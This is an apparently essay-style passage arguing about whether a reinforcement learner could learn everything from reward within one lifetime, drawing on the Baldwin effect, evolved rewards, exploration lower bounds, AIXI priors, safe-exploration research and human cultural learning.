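| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

At the start, this mixed population succeeds only about once in two generations, less often than the population that leaves everything to learning. But when a member succeeds, it has many children, and they inherit some of the genes that made its search short. As wrong genes become rarer, searches get shorter. Hinton and Nowlan's population solved the problem with far fewer organisms than the million or so that blind search would need. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Nothing that an organism learns enters its genes. Learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless, as Houghton (2024) explains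 in *Cooperation as well as learning*.

The process slows before it is complete. An organism with three learnable genes needs only about eight trials, so its fitness is 19.85, barely below the 20 of an organism with perfect genes. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) add in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that if learning were too easy from the start, there would be little selection pressure to fix any of the genes.

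In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the same learning rule fails 999 times in 1,000 without inherited knowledge and almost always succeeds once selection has fixed 15 genes. They admit that the problem is extreme and unrealistic. A learner gets no sign of progress until it has solved the whole problem, and real learners do better than random guessing. A learner needs to inherit less when its environment contains more hints.

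*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2023) makes a similar comparison with a proper reward-driven learning rule. A network of 70 artificial neurons receives two signals in a row, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. Sixteen rules could link the signals to the answer, and in one lifetime the network gets 400 trials with one of them. After each trial, a reward based on the network's error changes its connections.

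With random initial wiring, Miconi's networks hardly learned anything in 400 trials. Over 1,000 generations of 500 networks, an evolution strategy then adjusted the initial wiring and each connection's capacity to change. The evolved networks could learn to tell whether two signals were the same, although neither this task nor its opposite had come up during evolution. Learning it took a few hundred trials, after an evolution of 500,000 lifetimes, or 200 million trials. All 14 rules used during evolution had the same format as the new task, so the networks could inherit a way to hold the first signal in memory until the second arrived.

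### Where the reward comes from

Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that their organism has to recognise the good combination to know when to stop. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, note that the experimenters did the recognising for it. Real animals need some inner mechanism that judges whether an action was good for them. They have to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure and pain in the right circumstances, because pleasure and pain aren't features of the physical world. An animal could learn some of its standards, but it would need other standards to tell whether it was learning the right ones. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one standard must be innate, because otherwise there would be an infinite regress.

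This doesn't refute the premise for machines, because an engineer can supply the reward. But the content of the reward matters. A chess program's reward for winning contains almost no information about how to play, while an animal's rewards for sweetness, warmth and company contain a good deal of information about how to stay alive, none of which the animal discovered itself.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) showed that a reward can leave out something essential. They simulated agents that could choose when to mate. When the agents were rewarded for gaining energy, they lost interest in mating. When the researchers also rewarded mating, learning kept the population alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

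It may seem that the best reward for an animal would be fitness itself. Satinder Singh, a co-author of "Reward is enough", examined this with Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They defined what researchers now call the optimal reward problem. Take a particular learner, a range of worlds it might live in, and a measure F of how well a whole life went. The best reward function is then

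r* = the r that maximises E[ F(a life spent learning from r) ],

where E is the average over the worlds and over chance events during the life. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

In one simulation by Singh and his colleagues, an agent lives for 20,000 steps on a grid of 6 by 6 cells, with boxes in two of the corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and grab the food on the next step, before the food escapes. Fitness counts only meals, and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps. The researchers let agents learn from thousands of different reward functions and compared the average fitness each function produced. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no reward during the first half of its life. The best reward function also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it practiced on empty ones and was already good at opening them when the food arrived.

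No reward function would serve a perfect learner with unlimited time better than fitness itself. But a limited learner may die before it works out which early steps lead to fitness. A good reward function rewards those steps directly, so it contains knowledge about both the world and the learner's weaknesses. Batali and Grundy found something similar in their own simulations, where standards for judging actions evolved. The standards were fairly accurate but contained systematic distortions, which often improved the agents' behaviour.

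In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), including Silver and Singh, replaced the search through candidate rewards with gradient-based learning. Their reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's whole life so far as input. In one test, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stays in one place for the 200 episodes of a life. Before the next life, the goal moves and the agent starts again with a random policy, so only the reward function carries over. Over many lives, the reward function came to encourage agents to explore places they hadn't visited.

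The learned rewards also kept working when the researchers changed the effects of the agent's actions or gave the reward to a different kind of learner. Policies carried over from earlier lives performed poorly after such changes. Zheng, Oh and their colleagues explain this by the difference between knowing how to act and knowing what to aim for. An inherited policy works immediately, as the zebra's running does, but only for the body it was made for. An inherited reward suits many different bodies and surroundings, though it has no effect until the agent learns from it.

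### Evolved goals in a simulated world

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulates animals in a grid world that each inherit two small networks. The evaluation network stays fixed for life and rates how good the current situation is. The action network picks the next move, and its connections change with experience. The reward at each step is the improvement in the rating since the previous step. Animals whose ratings lead them to food and away from predators leave more offspring, so useful ratings can evolve without anyone specifying what is good.

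Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest. According to Mitchell and Forrest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner. In early generations, the genes for rating nearness to food stayed constant because animals needed them to learn to approach food. Later those genes began to vary, while the genes for the action network's starting connections became stable. By then the animals approached food by instinct and no longer needed to learn to do so, which is another example of the Baldwin effect.

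Ackley and Littman did not report error margins or many of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tried replacing the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules.

| Average survival of the population, in steps | Networks | Rule lists |
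| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Animals that moved entirely at random lasted 864 steps, slightly longer than networks with evolution only. Adding evolution to learning improved survival by 6 percent with networks and 11 percent with rule lists. These results are the most favourable to the premise in this section, but they come from a very easy world. An animal there sees six kinds of object in four directions and has four possible moves, so there isn't much to know in advance. Selection also had little time to work in 2,000 steps. Rule lists with learning alone outlasted networks with both learning and evolution, so the structure that the researchers chose for the animals mattered more than what the animals inherited from one another.

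### A brain in two parts

In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes makes a more specific proposal about what people inherit. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes claims that it learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning. It still inherits learning rules and a rough plan of which regions connect to which. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and among other things they compute the rewards.

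The Steering Subsystem has to recognise things to reward or punish them, so it has simple senses of its own. When something small and dark scuttles towards a child, for example, the brainstem can react to the movement, speed up the heart and signal that something bad is happening. The cortex has been learning about shapes and words, and it also learns which of its own patterns come before that signal. Later the word "spider" alone may frighten the child, even though the brainstem cannot understand words.

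If Byrnes is right, both sides in the argument about the zebra are partly right. The foal can run because of circuits in its brainstem and spinal cord, while its cortex may still have nearly everything to learn. The genome also has ample room for this design, because one learning rule can serve a large area of cortex. Most of the human brain would then be the sort of learner that defenders of the premise want, with no built-in knowledge of grammar or faces, but it would depend throughout life on a smaller system that does have such knowledge, at least in crude form.

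It is hard to test whether the cortex starts from scratch. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina and help to organise its visual system. Byrnes counts this as learning from data that the body generates. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that a well-organised cortex at birth is no evidence against his view. It also means that genes can supply training data as well as learning rules.

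### Chicks and machines with the same childhood

Comparisons between animals and machines are usually flawed because the two have seen different things. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, avoids this problem by controlling everything a newborn animal sees. In a 2013 experiment, he raised chicks from hatching in chambers with screens for walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it, so Wood could test them without food rewards. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed a different object, and he measured how long the chick stayed near each. A chick that couldn't tell them apart would spend equal time near both.

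The chicks recognised their object from angles they had never seen, even when it looked very different. Wood concluded that newborn brains have powerful machinery for recognising objects. That machinery could be inherited knowledge of objects or a good method for learning about them. A 2018 experiment by Wood and Samantha Wood points towards learning. Chicks were worse at recognising an object from new angles when it hadn't changed smoothly on the screen from one moment to the next. Inherited knowledge of objects presumably wouldn't depend on the order of the pictures.

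Wood's group then built virtual copies of the chambers and raised artificial agents in them. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), the agents were deep RL programs that moved around the chamber and got their reward from curiosity. Like chicks, they came to prefer the object they grew up with. Almost all of the chicks could recognise their object from new angles, but the agents tended to recognise it only from familiar ones. The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did.

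In the same year, the group reported a more successful model in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They recorded what an agent would see as it moved through the virtual chamber and used the images to train vision transformers, a general type of network with little built-in knowledge of images. The networks learned by self-supervision to give similar codes to images that appeared close together in time. They passed the same kind of test as the chicks after similarly limited visual experience.

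The transformers had no more innate knowledge of objects than the RL agents, yet they learned to recognise an object from new angles. This makes it less likely that the agents failed because they lacked inherited knowledge. The transformers had a better training signal for perception, so the chicks' advantage over the agents is stronger evidence against relying on reward alone than against learning from scratch. But comparing the chicks with the transformers isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on the networks' codes to read out which object was which, whereas a chick hatches with an urge that makes it use what it has learned.

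Evolution had no time to prepare people for many of the problems they are proudest of solving. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. A reader's brain has to adapt older abilities, such as recognising shapes and understanding speech, and the same must be true of calculus. So the premise is partly right, because nobody inherits anything specific to calculus. But everyone who has learned calculus inherited a set of rewards, some innate reactions and a brain that evolution had shaped for learning. No person has learned without these, so we can't conclude from human learning that a learner could do without them.

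## Rare rewards and fatal mistakes in a single life

The fourth premise is that one life's experience is enough. It fails if rewards are too rare to find in one lifetime, or if the learner makes a mistake it can't recover from.

### A lock with fifteen steps

Suppose a lock opens after the right sequence of 15 choices, with four options at each, and the learner gets a reward only when the lock opens. There are 4¹⁵ sequences, or about 1.07 billion. A learner that guesses at random, trying one sequence a second, needs about 34 years on average to open the lock, or about 17 years if it never repeats a sequence.

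Now suppose the learner can see which step it first got wrong. Each failed try then rules out one option at that step. Each of the 15 steps has at most three wrong options, so the learner fails at most 3 × 15 = 45 times and opens the lock by the 46th try.

| What a careful learner sees after a failed try | Average number of tries | Time at one try a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the lock is still shut | 537 million | 17 years |
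| Whether the first five and the first ten choices were right | 1,536 | 26 minutes |
| The step at which it first went wrong | 24 | 24 seconds |

The reward is the same in all three rows, so a learner that used only the reward would need 17 years for each lock, even the one that shows every mistake.

Some popular methods waste this information. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of epsilon-greedy exploration, where a program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. On a lock, all the estimates stay at zero until the first success, so the program has to find the whole sequence by luck, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps.

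### When exploration is feasible

Researchers use locks like these to prove lower bounds, the minimum number of attempts any method needs on the hardest problems of some kind. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) consider problems with H steps and K options at each step. They prove that every algorithm needs on the order of Kᴴ attempts to reliably find a nearly optimal policy on at least one such problem. The problem they construct has only 2H hidden states, but it gives almost no feedback before the end, so the learner has to consider every path separately.

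They also describe problems to which this bound doesn't apply. In these problems, the learner's current observation is enough to predict the reward still to come, each action has a fixed effect, and the learner starts with a list of prediction rules that includes the right one. Their algorithm then needs on the order of M × K² × H⁶ attempts, times factors for accuracy and the length of the list, where M is the number of hidden states per step. Going from 15 to 30 steps multiplies H⁶ by 64 and the number of sequences by a billion. The guarantee is loose, though. With two hidden states per step, M × K² × H⁶ is already 364 million for the 15-step lock.

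Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, study problems in which the learner can't see everything that matters, as in poker. If its observations reveal at least a little about the hidden state, the number of attempts it needs again grows as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially. Their algorithm reduces the attempts needed but not the computation, and in the worst case, planning in such a problem is infeasible even for a learner that knows all the rules.

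To guide a learner, observations have to reveal whether it is on the right path. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lock in which a hidden random code determines which scenes belong to the right path. The learner sees many scenes but can't tell from them that it has left the path. Its only clue is the reward at the end, which arrives with probability 1/2 if it left the path and 3/4 if it stayed.

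A learner can sometimes work out structure that isn't obvious. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents HOMER, a program that infers hidden states from complicated observations, and tests it on a "diabolical combination lock" with up to 100 steps and ten actions. Small rewards lead the learner astray, and random search has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding the best reward. HOMER needed exponentially fewer attempts than standard RL programs.

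In these examples, an easy problem and a hopeless one can have equally rare rewards. The difficulty depends on whether the environment contains a regularity that the learner can detect and its method can use. Lower bounds concern the worst case, so they don't show that the problems people face are hopeless. Liu and colleagues point out that RL systems have done well at poker despite the hidden cards.

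Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. If a learner already gives each right choice a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, it opens even the silent lock after an average of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 guesses, or nine hours. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related result for language models. Within its framework, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers sets a minimum running time for every algorithm, but not a minimum amount of data.

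*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a single competition math problem, where the model was rewarded only for a complete answer. A model that had first learned the correct derivation from examples reached 86 percent accuracy after RL. The unmodified model stalled at 10 percent, and a version that assigned the derivation almost no probability stayed at 0. The experiment covers only one problem, but its result is consistent with the calculation for the lock.

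### Universal agents and their priors

A defender of the premise might hope for a learner general enough to find any structure in its environment. The best-known design is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI, but many researchers have treated it as the ideal that real learners should approximate.

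Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this ideal depends heavily on the prior. The prior favors shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, where it adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it can determine whether an agent that chooses actions succeeds or fails completely.

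Suppose AIXI is in a room where it can expect a value of 0.2 if it stays, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prior gives 91 percent to a world in which anyone who leaves the room gets a reward of 0 forever, and 9 percent to a mixture of ordinary worlds. Even if leaving were worth the maximum of 1 in the ordinary worlds, the expected value of leaving would be only 0.09, so AIXI stays. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about what happens in the room, so nothing AIXI observes there can change the 91 percent.

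With priors of this kind, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI follow any computable policy that keeps its expected reward above a small threshold. For example, AIXI might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right. Some versions of AIXI come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a standard measure of machine intelligence. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is best under some prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that keeps AIXItl, a variant with limited computing time, from acting at all.

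These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, before it knows much, and it may never test its initial beliefs. Exceptions include agents that look ever further into the future in a class of simple worlds where they can always return to any earlier state.

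In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. The silent lock is a small example, since trying the sequences takes 17 years on average in any order. General learners are still possible because the world isn't a random draw from all possible problems, and a learner that expects regularities in it will often be right. But the learner needs that expectation before its first reward, so a defender of the fourth premise also has to explain where a learner that inherits nothing specific would get suitable assumptions.

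### Mistakes that end the learning

Some fears are justified, though AIXI's fear of leaving the room may be groundless. RL programs often learn to avoid death in a video game by dying thousands of times and starting again. An animal that makes a fatal mistake receives no further rewards and can't change its behaviour. *Reward Is Not Enough* lists "Don't die" among the goals that a reward signal can't directly teach within one lifetime. An animal can learn from pain instead when a danger hurts before it kills, as fire does, but a power line may kill without hurting first. A population can survive such deaths and evolve an inherited fear, much like the birds' aversion to red berries.

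*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues note that nearly all of learning theory avoids this case by assuming that a learner can recover from any error, for instance because someone regularly returns it to the start.

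### Why a thorough explorer comes to harm

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that it is dangerous for a learner to explore thoroughly enough to do well eventually. Their theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose expected reward in every computable environment approaches the best they can still achieve from where they are. This is a low standard, since even an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by getting as much reward as the trap allows. The theorem assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", a way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

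Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated" because a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities.

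For the proof, suppose the agent has pulled a lever a hundred times without benefit and never pulls it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the 101st pull leads to heaven. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to pull the lever again. The same argument applies after each further pull, and to any other course of action, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If some course of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts and keeps falling towards zero.

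One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to try, so neither he nor any sensible person is asymptotically optimal.

An agent that weighs probabilities can have good reasons to leave a question unanswered. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second may pay 1 from some unknown step onwards and pays 0 before that. At the start, the probability is 1/2 that the second action will never pay and 1/4 that it pays at once. With a discount of 0.9, trying it once at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it on step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is 102/103. Another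 try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should take the certain 0.5, even though the second action might still pay 1 later.

The theorem rules out a learner that is certain to master every possible world and stay safe in all of them. But it concerns unlimited time and doesn't establish how soon the harm comes, so it doesn't show that a learner will come to harm within thirty years, or that it can't do well in the world we live in.

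### Mentors and pessimists

Weaker guarantees are possible if the learner has help. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its action when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

An experiment tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid, where each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap with a penalty of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7 percent of its steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. However, the mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own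 mistaken beliefs.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent cautious. The agent considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its beliefs, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. With enough pessimism and a suitable set of models, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of disaster. Its designers don't have to list the disasters in advance. But the set of models has to include the true one, and the calculation is infeasible in general.

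Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a mentor alone isn't enough. In general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can gradually stop asking if the mentor's way of acting is regular enough to learn in a world without fatal errors.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to a learner that also has to earn reward, provided it can apply what it knows to similar situations. They prove that its average shortfall per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, but the bound may shrink too slowly for one life. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average then takes 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about 4 million times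 for n = 10. A real learner might improve faster than the bound guarantees.

### Getting it right the first time

People sometimes succeed at dangerous things on the first attempt, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did with the first crewed Moon landing in July 1969. In the exchange about Silver and Sutton's plans, Byrnes gave moon landings and prison escapes as examples of what a better RL algorithm would achieve. Such an algorithm would understand the world, make long plans and carry them out in unfamiliar situations, even with rare rewards and little data. He argued that human learning within one lifetime shows this is possible with modest computing, but said nobody had invented such an algorithm yet.

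Planning would make the 15-step lock easy for a learner with an accurate model of its mechanism. At a million simulated tries a second, the learner could test every sequence in 18 minutes and then open the real lock on the first attempt. A learner can also use planning to recognize that an action would be fatal without taking it. Someone who has seen a cup shatter on a stone floor can predict what would happen to them if they fell off a cliff.

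But the learner has to get the model from somewhere. Failed tries on the silent lock reveal nothing about its mechanism, so the learner would have to look inside or know similar locks. The engineers of the Moon landing used laws of motion that people had tested on other objects for centuries. People had also attempted many parts of the task before the first full landing. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed the approach down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Armstrong had practised in simulators and in a training craft on Earth, from which he once had to eject.

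Long plans also require an accurate model. If each of 15 steps goes as predicted 95 percent of the time and the planner can't correct errors along the way, the plan succeeds 46 percent of the time. With 99 percent per step, it succeeds 86 percent of the time.

Byrnes is right that a learner can find out what is deadly without dying. But his example gives less support to the idea that learning from reward alone is enough, because a world model, such as Dreamer's, learns mostly by prediction. He also uses people as proof that one lifetime is enough, but people start with inherited fears and rewards.

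### Curiosity and simulation

A curiosity reward for reaching something new would work well on a lock that shows how far the learner got, because every further step is new. On the silent lock all failures look alike, so the reward can't guide the learner. Where some mistakes are fatal, a curiosity reward can make things worse. It doesn't require outside facts, though, because the engineer supplies a rule for what counts as new and the learner gets the facts from its own observations.

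A program can crash any number of times in simulation, and engineers train driving programs this way. But a simulator with realistic crashes contains knowledge that its makers got from physics or from real accidents. A learner could instead build a simulator from its own experience, as Dreamer does, without any facts from outside. That simulator would be least reliable for the kinds of accident the learner has never had. Plaut and colleagues also expect a sufficiently general agent to meet situations that its laboratory training didn't cover.

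A company can also let a few robots crash and train the rest on the recordings. This works, but the learning no longer happens within one robot's lifetime.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that nearly every mistake is reversible, and the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Humans therefore show that one lifetime can be enough for a learner whose parents already know what is deadly, but they are weak evidence about a learner that has to discover everything from its own rewards.

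## Problems that no single person solved alone

The fifth premise is that individuals, within their own lifetimes, solve the problems that we credit to humans. Bitter manioc is a hard case for this premise. The root is a staple food in much of the tropics, but it contains compounds that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, cooks traditionally grate the root, wash the pulp, leave it for two days and then bake it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but some cyanide remains and can damage the nerves after years of eating it.

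The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses manioc to show how little one person can work out alone. A cook who learned only from her own rewards would soon drop the grating and waiting from the traditional recipe, because manioc that is just boiled tastes fine, takes less work and makes nobody ill within the week. To discover her mistake, she would have to connect an illness with thousands of meals eaten over many years. Nobody knows who devised the full recipe, and probably no single person did.

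Better-documented inventions also took many people. Archimedes calculated the area under a parabola in the third century BC. Newton and Leibniz turned the methods of several predecessors into a general calculus in the late 1600s, but mathematicians didn't define a limit precisely until the 1800s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed his bacteria, but he couldn't purify the penicillin responsible. A team in Oxford purified it about a decade later, and American factories then learned to mass-produce it.

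*Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) argues that societies accumulate adaptations too complex and interdependent for one generation to develop independently, so every child has to learn from others. The premise that individuals solved humanity's hardest problems alone, each within one lifetime, is false.

### Choosing a fair comparison

A student can learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians two thousand years to develop. People can solve such a problem within one lifetime if solving it means using the method, but not if it means inventing the method. A machine should face the same version of the problem as the people it is compared with.

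| Who learns | A human example | A comparable machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One learner alone | A deaf person who never meets another signer | One program without human data |
| One learner among teachers | A student of calculus | One program that learns from people or their writings |
| A population over many generations | The inventors of calculus | Many programs that pass on what they learn |

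Ineffable Intelligence's backers expect one learner alone to work out language, science and mathematics, which only a population of people has ever done.

The population also had far more computation. Roughly 100 billion people have been born. At 10²⁴ operations each, their brains performed up to 10³⁵ operations, about 200 million times as many as were used to train Grok 4. Most of this computation went into everyday life or into learning what others already knew, so a better organised learner might need much less.

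### Sutton and Patel on imitation

In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that children begin by imitating others. Sutton replied, "No, of course not," and argued that nobody shows infants which movements to make. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that nobody should base a theory on, and pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without it. In his view, animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation".

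Patel answered with Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could reason through all the steps. Novices therefore copy their elders, perhaps with small changes, and knowledge accumulates over the generations. Sutton's reply was milder than his earlier remarks. He said he thought about it the same way, but called this kind of learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning".

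Sutton and Patel agree about the seal hunt but disagree about how much it matters. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that Sutton's model of intelligence is the infant, whereas Patel is thinking of science and engineering. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain how people go to the moon and make semiconductors, which no other animal does. Patel's examples are the better test of a claim about every problem that humans solve.

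Sutton may still be right that imitation isn't a basic process. A girl who watches her father throw a harpoon can learn what a good throw looks like and what it does. She can't see his muscle commands, but she can find the right movements by practice. This combines the two processes that Sutton accepts. In the interview he says an agent's world model is "not learned from reward". Watching other people would be one more way to improve such a model.

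But even if imitation is made of simpler parts, one demonstration can replace nearly all of a learner's search. The silent lock with 15 steps takes a careful learner 17 years on average. If the learner has instead watched someone open it, and remembers each step with a probability of 90 percent, the chance of getting all 15 steps right is 0.9¹⁵, or about one in five.

Patel returned to the subject that October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argues that imitation learning is continuous with RL, and that a language model predicting the next word is doing RL with one-word episodes, where the reward depends on how well it predicted. This stretches the term "RL" too far, because training gives the model the right word and not just a grade for its prediction.

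Patel also concludes, more convincingly, that no machine-learning method perfectly describes how people absorb their culture. A new employee doesn't learn a job by predicting the next word or by pursuing one well-defined number. Patel thinks evolution produced an RL agent that can choose when to imitate.

### What groups add to individual learning

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested how much learning from others helps with a problem that people can also attempt alone. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order. When a participant compared two images, the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for finishing with fewer comparisons.

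The experiment had 3,450 participants in 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. (Pairs of populations shared a first generation.) The first generation worked alone. Everyone after that could learn from up to three members of the previous generation, who described and demonstrated their strategies. People in only half of the populations could see these teachers' scores before choosing among them.

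| | Average score, where 1 is the theoretical maximum |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 0.33 |
| Teachers' scores hidden, last four generations | 0.43 |
| Teachers' scores visible, last four generations | 0.51 |

Two strategies, selection sort and gnome sort, were much more common than the others. Six images form 15 pairs, and in selection sort a person compares all 15 in a fixed sequence, which always works. In gnome sort, the person compares neighbours, moves a misplaced image back until it no longer swaps, and then continues from where they left off. This is more efficient, since it takes five comparisons if the images start in the right order and about 11 on average from a random order. But gnome sort is harder to explain and learn because each step depends on the result of the last one.

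Only 20 of the 150 people who worked alone used gnome sort, but it became dominant in eight of the ten populations where people could see their teachers' scores. The easier selection sort became dominant in nine of the ten populations where they couldn't.

In a follow-up experiment, people working alone completed 52 trials, as many as four generations would, so each had more practice than any one member of the populations. They did better than people whose teachers' scores were hidden, but worse than people who could choose successful teachers.

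Still, the experiment doesn't show a group solving a problem that no individual could. Twenty people found gnome sort alone in their first few trials. At that rate, a group of 15 has an 88 percent chance of including someone who finds it. The population mainly helped by preserving the discovery. About 65 percent of those who learned from a high scorer failed to become high scorers themselves, so each user of a strategy needed roughly three pupils for it to survive. Showing people the scores led more of them to learn from the best users.

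A transmission-chain experiment that Maxime Derex and his colleagues published in 2019 comes closer to the case of manioc. People in 14 chains of five tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each person had five tries and saw the previous person's last two arrangements with their speeds. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. A group can therefore reach a good design that none of its members can explain.

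*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism for this kind of progress. In its model, information accumulates across generations because each person combines what they inherit with a little evidence of their own. This process is equivalent to Bayesian inference spread over many people. For example, suppose each person sees one clue that doubles the odds of the same hypothesis over its rival. Starting from even odds, one person alone reaches 2 to 1. If ten people each pass their odds to the next, the last person reaches 1,024 to 1 after seeing only one clue.

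Chains can also lose good ideas. *Hybrid social learning in human-Algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that algorithms can improve performance when they take part, but that human bias may prevent their solutions from surviving. Any population that learns by copying needs a way to recognise what is worth keeping. In Thompson's experiment, a visible score provided this, but new mathematical concepts may have no such score for decades.

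### A language without teachers

Until the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. They communicated with their families through home signs, small sets of gestures that differed from household to household. In 1977 a special school in Managua took in about 50 deaf children, and by 1983 there were more than 400 deaf pupils in two schools. Their teachers tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading, with little success. But on the playground and the school bus, the children pooled their gestures, and within a few years they had the beginnings of a new language.

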